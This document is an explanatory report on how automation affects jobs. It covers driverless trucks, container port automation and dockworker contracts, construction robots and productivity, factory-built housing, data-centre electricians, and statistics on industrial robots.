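Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021 if a person supervises them remotely. European Union rules from 2022 allow such vehicles to be approved in small numbers, including for trips between hubs. But national governments still control access to their roads, so a haulier crossing three countries may need permission from each. The Swedish company Einride runs electric trucks without cabs, mostly on short, slow, fixed routes. Its contracts were worth $167 million a year in November 2026, up 76% since June, according to Einride (2026). Einride also operates electric trucks with drivers, so this growth is a poor measure of driverless haulage.

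China has been cautious about driverless trucks on public highways, although its coal mines use thousands of driverless haul trucks. In late 2024 the self-driving company Pony.ai received permission to test convoys with a safety driver in only the first truck. A convoy of five would need one driver instead of five, but it would have to wait until five loads were going the same way.

### A shortage of drivers, or of good jobs

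Companies that sell driverless trucks often present them as a remedy for a shortage of drivers. Paxton, for instance, writes that drivers are becoming harder to hire despite good wages. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, put the shortage at about 80,000 drivers in 2021.

Burks and Monaco (2019) questioned the idea of a long-running driver shortage in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* They found that the market for drivers worked about as well as other markets for manual labour, and that people moved into trucking when it paid better than the alternatives. In most markets, an employer that can't fill jobs raises the wage, so a shortage that lasts for decades needs some explanation beyond a lack of people able to drive.

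Turnover is the most likely reason that trucking companies always seem short of drivers. At large American companies that haul full truckloads over long distances, annual turnover has averaged more than 90%. At 90% turnover, a company with 1,000 drivers has to hire 900 people a year just to stay the same size. Many of the drivers who leave go to another trucking company. They are usually paid by the mile, which often means little or nothing for hours spent waiting at a warehouse, and they may be away from home for weeks. Companies that combine many small shipments tend to pay more and offer more regular schedules, and they lose far fewer drivers.

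Hauliers' difficulties are real, since a company that raised pay alone might lose customers to cheaper rivals. But driverless trucks replace jobs that people leave because of the working conditions, which is different from filling jobs that nobody will take. If driverless trucks hold down freight rates, they could also make it harder for drivers on the remaining long routes to get better pay.

With turnover this high, hauliers, like warehouse companies, could cut many jobs by not replacing people who leave. Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) modelled this for the US Department of Transportation in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*. They found that ordinary departures could absorb the fall in long-haul jobs if hauliers adopted the trucks at a slow or moderate pace, and they expected layoffs only if adoption was fast.

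### No measured effect on jobs so far

Driverless trucks have not yet had a measured effect on the employment or pay of American truck drivers. There are too few of these trucks for an effect to appear in national statistics. If Aurora reached its target of 200 trucks and each did the work of two drivers, they would replace the work of 400 people, or 0.02% of heavy truck drivers. Freight demand, fuel prices and changes in licensing rules routinely change employment by much more than that.

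The clearest evidence of displaced work is from the Permian Basin. Kodiak's trucks logged 58,000 driverless hours in 22 months. If a full-time driver works 2,500 hours a year, that equals the work of about 13 drivers on average, and more by the end because the fleet was growing. It is unclear from this figure whether Atlas dismissed drivers, moved them to other routes or hired fewer.

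## Automated cranes and vehicles in container ports

The first automated container terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993, according to Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis. Driverless vehicles were carrying containers there fifteen years before Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks. Yet only 77 of the world's roughly 850 main container terminals, about 9%, were even partly automated in 2025, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. The share is low even though ports seem ideal for automation, since a terminal is a controlled site, its loads come in a few standard sizes, and dockworkers in rich countries earn high wages. Cost partly explains the low share, as does the bargaining power of dockworkers in the United States.

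### From the ship to the gate

A quay crane lifts an imported container off the ship and sets it down on the quay or on a vehicle. A vehicle then takes it to the yard, where a second crane stacks it. When a truck comes to collect the container, the yard crane retrieves it from the stack and lowers it onto the trailer. At the gate, the terminal checks the truck and container numbers and lets the driver leave.

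Gates are the easiest part of a port to automate. Cameras read the container numbers, radio tags identify the truck, and a clerk in an office checks the result. Yard cranes usually come next. They run on fixed tracks or lanes above the stacks, so software can rearrange containers without anyone nearby, though a remote operator often guides a container the last few inches onto a truck. Driverless vehicles between quay and yard need an area without pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Quay cranes are the hardest to automate because the ship moves with the wind and water while the crane lines up with a container.

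The industry usually classes a terminal as semi-automated if automatic cranes stack the containers but people drive the vehicles from the quay, and as fully automated if the vehicles are driverless too. At a fully automated terminal in Rotterdam or Qingdao, in China, driverless vehicles take containers from the quay to automatic stacking cranes. People still supervise the quay cranes, secure containers on the ship and repair the machines. At a conventional terminal on the US East Coast, an operator sits in each quay crane, and people also drive the yard vehicles and operate the yard cranes.

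The US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones in *Port Infrastructure* (2024). All twenty had automated some of their gates, tracking or record-keeping, but nine of the foreign ports had automated equipment for moving containers, compared with four of the American ones.

### What the studies found

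The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) covered 53 partly automated terminals, which had about 4% of world capacity. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that the study found automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location and organisation mattered more. Automation cut labour costs but raised capital costs, so any overall saving depended on local wages and how many workers the machines replaced. A few terminals had moved their quay crane operators to a remote operations centre, with mixed results.

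The GAO report's evidence is weaker than its title might suggest. GAO found no usable data on the effects of automation, so it relied on interviews with 34 organisations, including 25 ports or terminal operators and only two unions. Most of the organisations said that automation could raise capacity and efficiency. But two operators, one American and one foreign, said that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Fog can blind the sensors, and a person has to step in when something unexpected happens.

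Terminal operators are more positive. Knatz and colleagues identified 62 automated terminals in late 2021, nine more than the forum, so the two counts must use different definitions. A survey of managers at 32 of them found that most of the expected benefits had materialised, according to PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation*. Managers who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars might be reluctant to call a project a failure, and the other 30 terminals may have done worse. By contrast, a study for two international dockworkers' organisations found no evidence that full automation raised productivity, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation. The study's sponsors had an interest in that finding, but it agrees with the forum's.

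The forum and the people GAO interviewed disagree about which ports suit automation. The forum favoured ports that serve their own region, because they have a steady flow of cargo. Ports that mostly move containers from one ship to another can lose traffic suddenly, leaving expensive machines idle. GAO's interviewees thought those ship-to-ship ports were better suited, because moving containers between ships is simpler than dealing with trucks and trains. Both could be right, since one argument is about financial risk and the other about engineering.

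Automation is widely thought to need a lot of cargo. One of GAO's interviewees put the minimum at 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), which count a 40-foot container as two. Most American ports handle less. Several ports and operators said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost of the equipment, by which time it might need replacing. Automating a new terminal is also much easier than converting one that has to keep working.

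### Cheaper without being faster

A terminal can cut its labour bill without handling ships any faster, because one person can supervise several machines even if each is a little slow. Suppose an operator costs $100 an hour, including benefits:

| Yard crane | Moves per crane per hour | Cranes per operator | Operator cost per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the cab | 20 | 1 | $5.00 |
| Remote, shared operator | 18 | 4 | $1.39 |
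| Remote, one operator each | 18 | 1 | $5.56 |

When automated cranes share an operator, they are 10% slower, but the operator cost per move falls by 72%. A terminal that makes a million moves a year this way would save about $3.6 million, but it would still lose money on the automation if the cranes cost an extra $4 million a year.

Faster yard cranes might not shorten a ship's stay in port. If the quay crane makes 25 lifts an hour, a yard that can take 40 containers an hour won't get the ship out any sooner than one that can take 30. But automated yard cranes can stack containers closer together, which is valuable to a port with no room to expand.

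### Jobs at automated terminals

In the most specific estimate of job losses, the Economic Roundtable, a research organisation, estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). SupplyChainBrain reports that this was nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, and that the West Coast dockworkers' union commissioned the study. The figure depends on an assumption about what employment would have been without the machines, as do the estimates of Amazon's avoided hires.

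GAO describes two American terminals. One expanded onto empty land and installed automated yard cranes. It needed fewer workers for the equipment, but the extra cargo created hundreds of jobs. The other spent ten years rebuilding an existing site, doubled its capacity and cut longshore jobs while adding skilled ones. Its total labour costs rose, partly because it handled more cargo. These are the operators' own accounts, but the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* also notes that growth or decline in trade may affect jobs more than automation does.

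Automation may also make work safer. One operator told GAO that its terminal went from two or three injuries a month to none in the months after it installed automated cranes. But the forum found little solid data showing that automation makes terminals safer overall.

### The 2024 strike and the contract that followed

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) held its first coastwide strike in almost 50 years, closing 36 ports on the East and Gulf coasts, according to Supply Chain Connect's *U.S Dockworkers Approve New Labor Contract*. About 45,000 dockworkers took part. They returned to work after three days, when employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, as Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports. The two sides postponed negotiations over automation until January, and members ratified the full contract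 in February 2025.

The ILA argued that even semi-automated cranes would replace its members. It broke off talks in November over the employers' proposals for these cranes, and wanted to remove contract language allowing any degree of automation, according to S&P Global. Representatives of one union told GAO that terminals automate to shift profits from workers to operators. The pay rise made the dispute more pressing, because each hour of labour a machine saves will be worth 62% more to the employer by the end of the contract.

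The employers, represented by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), replied that ports short of land could handle much more cargo only with modern equipment. They cited an unnamed port where container volume and union jobs had both doubled since it installed automated yard cranes, according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*. The example supports the claim that these cranes add capacity. If the figures are right, union labour per container stayed about the same, which suggests that a port can benefit from the cranes without reducing it.

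USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, treats each kind of equipment differently:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and equipment | Forbidden |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | Forbidden |
| New yard cranes | Allowed, including by remote control, with at least one operator per crane when serving ships and trucks at the same time |
| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides settle staffing, or an arbitrator does |
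| Minor changes that don't affect jobs or hours | Allowed if representatives of both sides agree |

The ban on full automation is narrow because the contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", a definition the terminals in Rotterdam might not meet. The separate ban on remote quay cranes and the staffing rule for yard cranes probably protect more jobs. In the example above, the staffing rule would prevent one operator from running four cranes, which would remove the whole saving in operators' wages, but a terminal could still gain from denser stacks. When yard cranes are serving only ships, the number of operators is negotiated locally.

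The union can delay other technology but cannot block it permanently. The employer must give notice before buying it and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. An employer that breaks the rules may have to pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

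### A dispute in Virginia

The first major test of these rules came in April 2025. WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025) reports that union members found new semi-automated yard cranes going up at a terminal in Norfolk that month. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority and its chief executive, and called Virginia the port most resistant to the new rules.

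By late February 2026, a federal judge had dismissed the longshore union's lawsuit over automation at Virginia's ports. He found that the union hadn't shown that the port authority broke the contract, according to MGN's *Virginia Ports Prevail in Automation Lawsuit* (2026). But the authority had argued that the employer was a separate body, Virginia International Terminals, according to FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The decision may leave open whether that employer should have consulted the union first. It is also weak evidence about jobs, because the staffing rule applies to new yard cranes regardless of who wins in court.

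The wage increases have gone ahead on schedule. Since October 2026 the top rate has been $54 an hour, and new dockworkers have started at $30.

### The older bargain on the West Coast

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' leader, Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machines in return for retirement and other benefits, according to Fortune (2024). These included guaranteed earnings if machines reduced the available work. The deal made it easier to introduce containers, and later contracts applied the same principle to robots. In a letter, the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), quoted a contract clause recognising that robotic terminals "necessarily" displace traditional longshore work. Another clause bars the union from interfering with employers' right to use labour-saving devices.

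East Coast dockworkers also won compensation for containers, but they kept more control over which machines employers could use. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on each ton of containerised cargo that union members didn't pack or unpack, and the money supplements dockworkers' wages. Because the royalty depends on tonnage, dockworkers can benefit from growing traffic even if each ton takes fewer hours of work.

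All three fully automated terminals in the United States are in California, according to CBS News. Employers on both coasts could buy the same technology and had controlled sites and high wages, so the difference in bargaining terms probably explains much of this. But Los Angeles and Long Beach are also the country's two largest container ports, and some operators bought electric automated vehicles partly to meet California's emissions rules. According to the UCLA Labor Center (2023), only three of the 12 terminals at these two ports had any automation by 2023, nine years after the first equipment arrived, so permission to automate did not make it worthwhile everywhere.

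Dockworkers in California still have bargaining power despite automation. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, who control the terminal gates and make up 2% of the workforce at Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a new contract. A strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

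## Machines on building sites

Building sites are harder to automate than container terminals because they change every day, while a terminal keeps the same cranes, lanes and stacks for decades. Construction is also one of the least digitised industries, but its reliance on paper records explains only a small part of why it uses so few autonomous machines. At a Japanese dam, where the site resembled a mine, driverless machines did most of the spreading and compacting. Inside houses and offices, robots have taken over only parts of a few tasks.

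### What makes a site hard for a machine

*Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes what engineers at the equipment maker Komatsu and the software company Earthbrain learned from adapting a tracked carrier, which moves loads around a site, to drive itself. Their laser map of a test site included traffic cones, heaps of soil that other machines would soon reshape, and clouds of dust. Heavy vehicles also alter the ground they drive over, so a map may need updating every hour. Mud splashes low sensors, high ones leave blind spots around the machine, and an excavator's arm can block the view of sensors mounted in between.

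The first version of the carrier had no obstacle sensors. The engineers left them out to put it to work sooner, reasoning that a building site is easier to control than a public road. Workers and other machines carried satellite positioning devices, and the software paused the carrier if a device entered its zone. But the system would not detect a delivery driver who entered without one.

Machines face other difficulties inside a building. Satellite signals are weak or absent, and plumbers, electricians and plasterers share the same rooms. Tasks are short and varied. A plasterer might spend an hour on one wall, then carry the tools upstairs and start on a wall of a different shape. A robot that weighs several hundred kilograms needs a lift, a clear floor and someone to move it.

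Digital models also often differ from what has been built. If a concrete column stands three centimetres from its position in the model, a robot that follows the model exactly may mark a wall in the wrong place. An experienced worker would notice and ask the architect or adjust the wall.

### Half a century of falling productivity

American builders produce less per worker than they did in 1970, according to official statistics. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) puts the fall by 2020 at about 40%, based on inflation-adjusted value added, which is roughly sales minus purchases from other firms. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, puts it at more than 30%. Manufacturing output per worker grew more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

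Such a long decline looks like a statistical mistake, so Goolsbee and Syverson checked each part of the calculation. Overcounting workers would make productivity look too low, but three counts of construction employment moved together and grew more slowly after 1970. Missing undocumented workers would make productivity look too high, so this can't explain the decline. Builders didn't lack equipment either. The value of their capital rose 7.8-fold from 1950, compared with 6.5-fold in the whole economy.

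The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on the price index used. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing what customers spent by a price index. After 1970, the index for construction rose by 5.47% a year, while prices in general rose by 3.37%. Over fifty years, that gap makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

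That doesn't prove the construction index wrong, because inefficient builders would also have to charge more. Materials prices rose about as fast as prices in general, and builders' pay and profit margins explained only a small part of the gap. So either builders needed more labour and materials for each building, or the index missed improvements in quality that didn't require costlier inputs.

Counting homes avoids the price index altogether.

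| Homes completed per employee | First five years | Last five years |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family builders, 1990–2020 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Multi-family builders, 1990–2020 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| All residential builders, 1972–2002 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The oldest series includes people who repair and remodel homes, so its level isn't comparable with the others. Houses also got bigger. Measured by floor area, output per worker in single-family building rose by about 0.5% a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. Floor area doesn't capture improvements in wiring and insulation, which could account for some of the remaining gap. The evidence for stagnation is therefore stronger than the evidence for a 40% fall, though all of this evidence covers only housing.

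The problem is not only American. Construction productivity fell in 16 of the 29 countries with OECD data for 1996 to 2019.

### Small projects and small firms

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, found that the number of homes built per American construction worker changed little between 1900 and 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. They blame local land-use rules, which multiplied around the time the decline began. In their theory, the rules keep projects small, which keeps firms small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods.

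The size of a project could matter because a larger one spreads fixed costs over more houses. If a builder spends $500,000 on a new design and the machines to make it, that adds $1,000 to the cost of each house on an estate of 500, but $50,000 to each on a project of ten.

Several facts fit this account. Building firms are especially small and unproductive where land-use rules are strict. According to a summary of the research from the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research as construction companies do, and patents per employee fell in construction after 1970 while they soared in manufacturing. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* notes that car makers went from producing 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to about 25 in 2020. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that homebuilding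 firms would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers, but this assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

That assumption is uncertain because builders may be small for good reasons. Demand for housing swings sharply, and a contractor that hires specialists for each job can shrink in a slump more easily than one with a large payroll. Builders may also grow because they are already productive. Land-use rules are a less obvious explanation for poor productivity in road building or repairs, and countries with different rules have similar problems.

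Goolsbee and Syverson also found that American states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of construction and, if anything, lost some, even though work in most industries tends to move towards more productive producers. Land-use rules, local licensing or the difficulty of moving crews and equipment could prevent such growth. A robot that halves the time needed for one task would not remove any of these obstacles.

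### A dam that worked like a mine

Kajima, one of Japan's largest contractors, had much better conditions for automation at the Naruse dam in Akita, a northern prefecture. The dam is 755 metres long and contains about 4.85 million cubic metres of material, mostly a mixture of cement, sand and gravel. Heavy snow stops work in winter, so speed matters in the other months. Kajima controls access to the site, and the machines repeat the same steps thousands of times. Trucks deliver the mixture, bulldozers spread it and rollers compact it.

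Kajima adapted ordinary machines instead of designing new ones. It added satellite positioning, laser scanners and a computer to each machine, according to International Water Power's *How automated dam construction tackles Japan’s workforce shortage* (2026). It also fitted a roller with a device that turns the existing steering wheel. The bulldozers already had electronic controls that the computer could use. Engineers recorded skilled operators at work and used the data and AI methods to program the machines.

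出石 and 浜本 (2024), in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション*, report that a scheduling program can plan a 12-hour shift for a whole site, with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks, in around ten minutes. Three operators in a control room in Odawara, south-west of Tokyo, ran 14 machines at a dam. Other staff in the same room steered excavators remotely to trim the dam's sloping edges, where the work was too irregular to automate.

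Driverless trucks came last. *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (石川, 高木 and colleagues, 2024) describes trucks that reverse for up to 600 metres to the bulldozers, which saves turning round but would be very hard for a human driver. Satellite positioning was normally accurate to two centimetres, but the error could reach three metres beneath the loading equipment. There the truck estimated its position from its speed and rate of turn. In a test, it stopped about 80 centimetres short of its target, which was within the permitted limit.

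At Naruse, driverless machines covered up to 98% of the area of a layer, and in May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic metres, a Japanese record for a month. One controller could run seven trucks, whereas the conventional method would have needed 11 people, according to Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025). Part of that saving came from Naruse's 800-metre conveyor belt, because trucks in the conventional method would have driven to the mixing plant. 石川 and colleagues put the saving compared with Naruse's earlier method at up to six people, which suggests that the conveyor accounts for the other four.

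Human drivers still hauled most of the loads. The driverless trucks worked for three and a half months in total, and on their busiest day ran for about four hours and carried 47 loads. A truck of that model holds about 55 tonnes, so 47 loads would be roughly 1,100 cubic metres, compared with an average of 9,000 cubic metres a day in the record month.

The project still needed many other workers. The Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture reported 376 people on the job at the end of December 2024, just after the main fill was finished. Running 14 machines with three controllers saves 11 operators at a time, or 22 over two shifts, which is a large share of the machine operators but a small share of the dam's total workforce.

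Kajima next used one driverless bulldozer and one driverless roller on a smaller earthworks job near Sendai, where people drove the four trucks that supplied them. 出石 and 浜本 say the barriers to wider use include the cost of converting machines, the lack of good networks on short projects and the absence of safety rules. The Naruse trucks also ran on flat ground, and the system could not yet handle slopes and hairpin bends. Another Japanese contractor, Obayashi, had raised productivity by only about 10% on a robot-assisted dam because people still had to watch and guide the machines, according to Global Construction Review.

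### Robots inside houses and offices

Makers of construction robots have concentrated on tasks that cover large surfaces or repeat one movement. The speeds below are the makers' own claims and usually exclude setup time.

| Task and robot | Claimed speed | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Marking floors, HP SitePrint | Up to 10 times manual marking | Clearing the floor, setting up, correcting the plan |
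| Tying reinforcing bars, TyBot | About 1,100 ties an hour | Placing the bars, tying enough to hold them, supervising |
| Finishing drywall, Canvas | Two days instead of about a week | Hanging boards, running the machine, touching up |
| Laying bricks, SAM | 800 to 1,200 a day, against about 500 for a mason | Loading bricks, smoothing joints, building corners |

A layout robot prints the positions of walls and pipes on a bare floor, a job that people traditionally do with tape measures and chalk lines. It needs a digital plan, so poor digitisation holds back this kind of automation. The robot TyBot travels on a frame above the steel bars of a bridge deck and ties them together with wire at each crossing. A bridge deck is wide, flat and open to the sky, so robots can work there more easily than in most buildings.

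Prices are harder to find than speeds. SAM cost about $500,000 when it went on sale in the 2010s. Makers of some other robots rent them out or charge by use, so a small contractor doesn't have to buy one. They rarely publish comparable counts of machines in regular use, so claims that construction robots are now common deserve caution.

The number of days a bricklaying robot works each year matters as much as its speed. At $400 a day per person, two masons and a labourer who lay 1,000 bricks a day cost $1.20 a brick. A robot that lays 1,200 with one mason and one labourer lowers the labour cost to 67 cents a brick, saving $640 a day compared with laying the same number by hand. If the robot costs $500,000 and lasts five years, its owner must recover $100,000 a year, plus repairs. The robot would save $128,000 a year in wages if it worked 200 days, but only $64,000 if it worked 100. Delays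 from scaffolding, bad weather and transport between sites may keep it below 200 days.

Finishing one task sooner may not finish the building sooner. If a layout robot marks a floor on Monday instead of Friday, and the electricians are booked for the following week, the contractor saves some labour but no time. A large contractor can rearrange its schedule and move the robot between many projects, which a firm with five employees can't do.

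Large Japanese contractors are among the most active users. Kajima began full-scale use of autonomous mobile robots on its sites in November 2026 (Hải Ninh, *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI*, 2026). Its rival Shimizu is still testing humanoid robots in the field (Quirke, *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*, 2026). Both face a severe shortage of workers. Japan's construction workforce fell from 6.85 million in 1997 to 4.83 million in 2023, according to Uchiito and colleagues, so robots there may fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

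### Excavators without operators

Excavators are harder to automate than haul trucks because they must push into soil of unknown resistance and avoid buried objects. Companies often announce "autonomous" excavators without saying whether a customer is paying for the digging or whether an operator is still in the cab. A paid job with an operator in the cab may produce useful data, but it doesn't save labour.

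Built Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, has been selling its technology for use on real projects for years. It began with kits that let ordinary excavators dig trenches on their own, then turned to solar farms. Its machines there work alongside a small crew, using satellite positioning to find where each steel pile should go and driving it into the ground to support the panels. Solar farms are the kind of site where automation is easiest, because a large one needs thousands of nearly identical piles on open, fenced land.

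Bedrock Robotics, founded in 2024 by former engineers from the robotaxi company Waymo, is trying to automate general digging. In 2025 its excavators moved about 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a factory site, loading it into trucks driven by people, while operators stayed in the excavator cabs to supervise. This was work on a customer's site, but the volume was less than six average days' worth at Naruse in the record month. The company raised $270 million in February 2026 and aimed to have its first excavators without operators working for customers that year. The investment shows confidence in the technology but is not evidence of how many operators the machines have replaced.

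The Japanese contractor Taisei has gone further on at least one embankment job, where machines loaded, hauled and spread material without operators on board, according to an award entry published by JCMA (2026), a Japanese construction machinery association. Taisei separated the work area from the rest of the site and used several layers of safety equipment. Like Kajima's figures, this is the contractor's own account.

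In Singapore, driverless digging was still a trial in late 2026. AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026) reports that Kajima and JTC, a government agency that develops industrial land, started testing machines converted to dig without a driver in September. Staff watch from a distance and step in when something goes wrong. The partners hope to halve the number of skilled operators needed, and may add bulldozers and dump trucks in 2027. JTC has at least 800 hectares of earthworks planned over five years, so it could spread the cost of the technology over far more work than a typical builder could.

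Equipment makers are preparing for a larger market. Komatsu has partnered with AIM Intelligent Machines to automate bulldozers and excavators, according to RER's *Komatsu and AIM Intelligent Machines Enter Strategic Partnership for Autonomous Operation* (2026). The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026) reports that Komatsu is also developing three driverless dump trucks for quarries and construction sites with the software company TIER IV, and hopes to deploy them in 2027. If manufacturers sell machines that can already take computer commands, contractors will not have to pay for the conversions that Kajima found expensive.

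### Moving the work to a factory

Builders can also avoid the problems of a changing site by doing more of the work in a factory. There, a carpenter stays in one place while the walls move past, rain doesn't stop production, and a machine that nails frames together can work all day. Factory building makes automation easier, but many factories employ people who use much the same hand tools as workers on a building site.

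Katerra was the most expensive attempt at factory building in the United States. Founded in California in 2015, it raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and tried to design buildings, make their parts and run the construction sites. It took on many kinds of building before it had a stable product. It ran over budget on projects and went bankrupt in 2021. The pandemic and the collapse of one of its lenders added to its problems, so the failure is better evidence against expanding too quickly than against factory building in general.

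Falling demand is a bigger risk for a housing factory than for a conventional builder, who can hire fewer subcontractors. If a factory's fixed costs are $20 million a year, they add $20,000 to each home when it makes 1,000 homes and $50,000 when it makes 400. Local rules make steady demand harder to achieve, because a standard house may need changes in every town or may not be allowed at all. American factories shipped more than half a million mobile homes a year in the early 1970s but about 100,000 in 2024, even though a national code lets them sell the same design across the country. Reasons for the decline include zoning rules that exclude these homes from many neighbourhoods, tighter lending and the homes' poor reputation.

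Sweden shows that building homes in factories can be a lasting business. By common estimates, more than four fifths of its detached houses use large factory-made parts. Lindbäcks, a family company in the north, builds apartments as complete wooden rooms with kitchens and bathrooms fitted, and cranes stack them on site. Machines cut and assemble much of the framing, while people do much of the fitting out. The company developed its methods over decades and kept to a narrow range of buildings, whereas Katerra did almost the opposite. Swedish factories still suffer from swings in demand, and several cut staff after housing starts fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023.

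### Electricians for data centres

Robots were taking over small parts of building work, while AI companies were creating much more of it. US spending on data-centre construction was about $40 billion a year by mid-2025, roughly double the level two years earlier, according to the Census Bureau. These buildings need an unusual amount of wiring, switchgear, backup power and cooling. The electricians' union, the IBEW, estimates that electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of the cost.

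Construction workers on data centres seem to earn considerably more than those on other projects. Skillit, a company that helps contractors hire, reported in late 2025 that they averaged about $81,800 a year, 32% more. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because data centre projects employ more electricians and other highly skilled workers, and many of the jobs involve long hours or living away from home.

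National figures show a much weaker effect, at least up to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 electricians' jobs that year, 11% more than in 2019. Their median pay also rose by 11%, to $62,350, but consumer prices rose by about 23%, so the typical electrician could buy less. Even at $40 billion a year, data centres accounted for less than 2% of American construction spending, which helps explain how contractors in northern Virginia or central Texas could compete fiercely for electricians without raising the national median much. Most of the AI building boom also came after these pay figures.

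Despite the boom, construction employment stayed at around 8.3 million in 2025, because housebuilders lost workers while specialist contractors on commercial and industrial projects were hiring. A laid-off house framer can't immediately become an electrician, because the apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

It is also unclear how long the extra work will last. A large data centre may need thousands of builders at its peak but only a few hundred permanent staff, so electricians depend on companies continuing to start new projects. Contractors are also ordering more electrical rooms and cooling units ready-made from factories, so they need fewer electricians on site.

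## Industrial robots and local employment in the United States, Germany and China

Work in a car factory is much more predictable than work on a building site. The same parts reach the same spot thousands of times a day, and the product may hardly change for years. Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s, long enough for economists to measure what happened to jobs in the surrounding areas. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled arm or similar machine that moves on at least three axes and can be reprogrammed for new tasks.

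Research on the United States and China found that people in the places most exposed to robots became less likely to have a job. German factories also lost jobs, but service firms in the same areas added enough to replace them.

### Who buys the robots

About 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed 603,000 robots that year, as Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%.

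The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) gets sales figures from nearly all the world's robot suppliers, according to its *World Robotics Industrial Robots*. Nobody counts the robots that factories scrap, so the IFR estimates the number in use by assuming that each one works for about 12 years.

Electronics and car makers buy almost half of all industrial robots. The global figures below come from Müller (2025), *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, and the Chinese figures come from Xinhua (2026), *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*.

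| Share of new robots | World, 2024 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 24% | 27% |
| Cars | 23% | 22% |
| Metal and machinery | 16% | 22% |
| All others, including unknown buyers | 37% | 28% |

Food makers bought only 4% of the world's new robots, and makers of plastics and chemicals 5%. The car industry accounts for a larger share of new robots in the United States than elsewhere. It took 13,500 of the roughly 38,000 installed there in 2025, or 36%, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *Press Releases*. An area that makes neither cars nor electronics therefore usually has few robots, even if it has many factories.

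### Two world averages for the same year

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. The IFR has published two world averages for 2024. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gave 177, while the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, from April 2026, gave 132. The second figure is lower because the IFR had started using new Chinese labour statistics, which cut China's density from 567 to 166.

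Dividing the number of robots by the density shows how many workers each figure assumes:

| | Robots in 2024 | Workers implied by the old density | Workers implied by the new density |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.03 million | 36 million | 122 million |
| World | 4.66 million | 263 million | 353 million |

The revision to China's figure accounts for 86 million of the 90 million workers added to the world total.

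The IFR's old count of Chinese manufacturing workers was clearly too low. In the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, its president in 2024 put the workforce at around 37 million. But China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people, as the blogger ameliakmichael pointed out in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. The blogger suspected the IFR had used an official category that leaves out private companies and rural firms. The new density implies a workforce close to the combined census total of 123 million.

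The world average of 132 is the better figure, and older claims that Chinese factories have more robots per worker than American or German ones are wrong. China buys far more robots than any other country, but it also has far more factory workers.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
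| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

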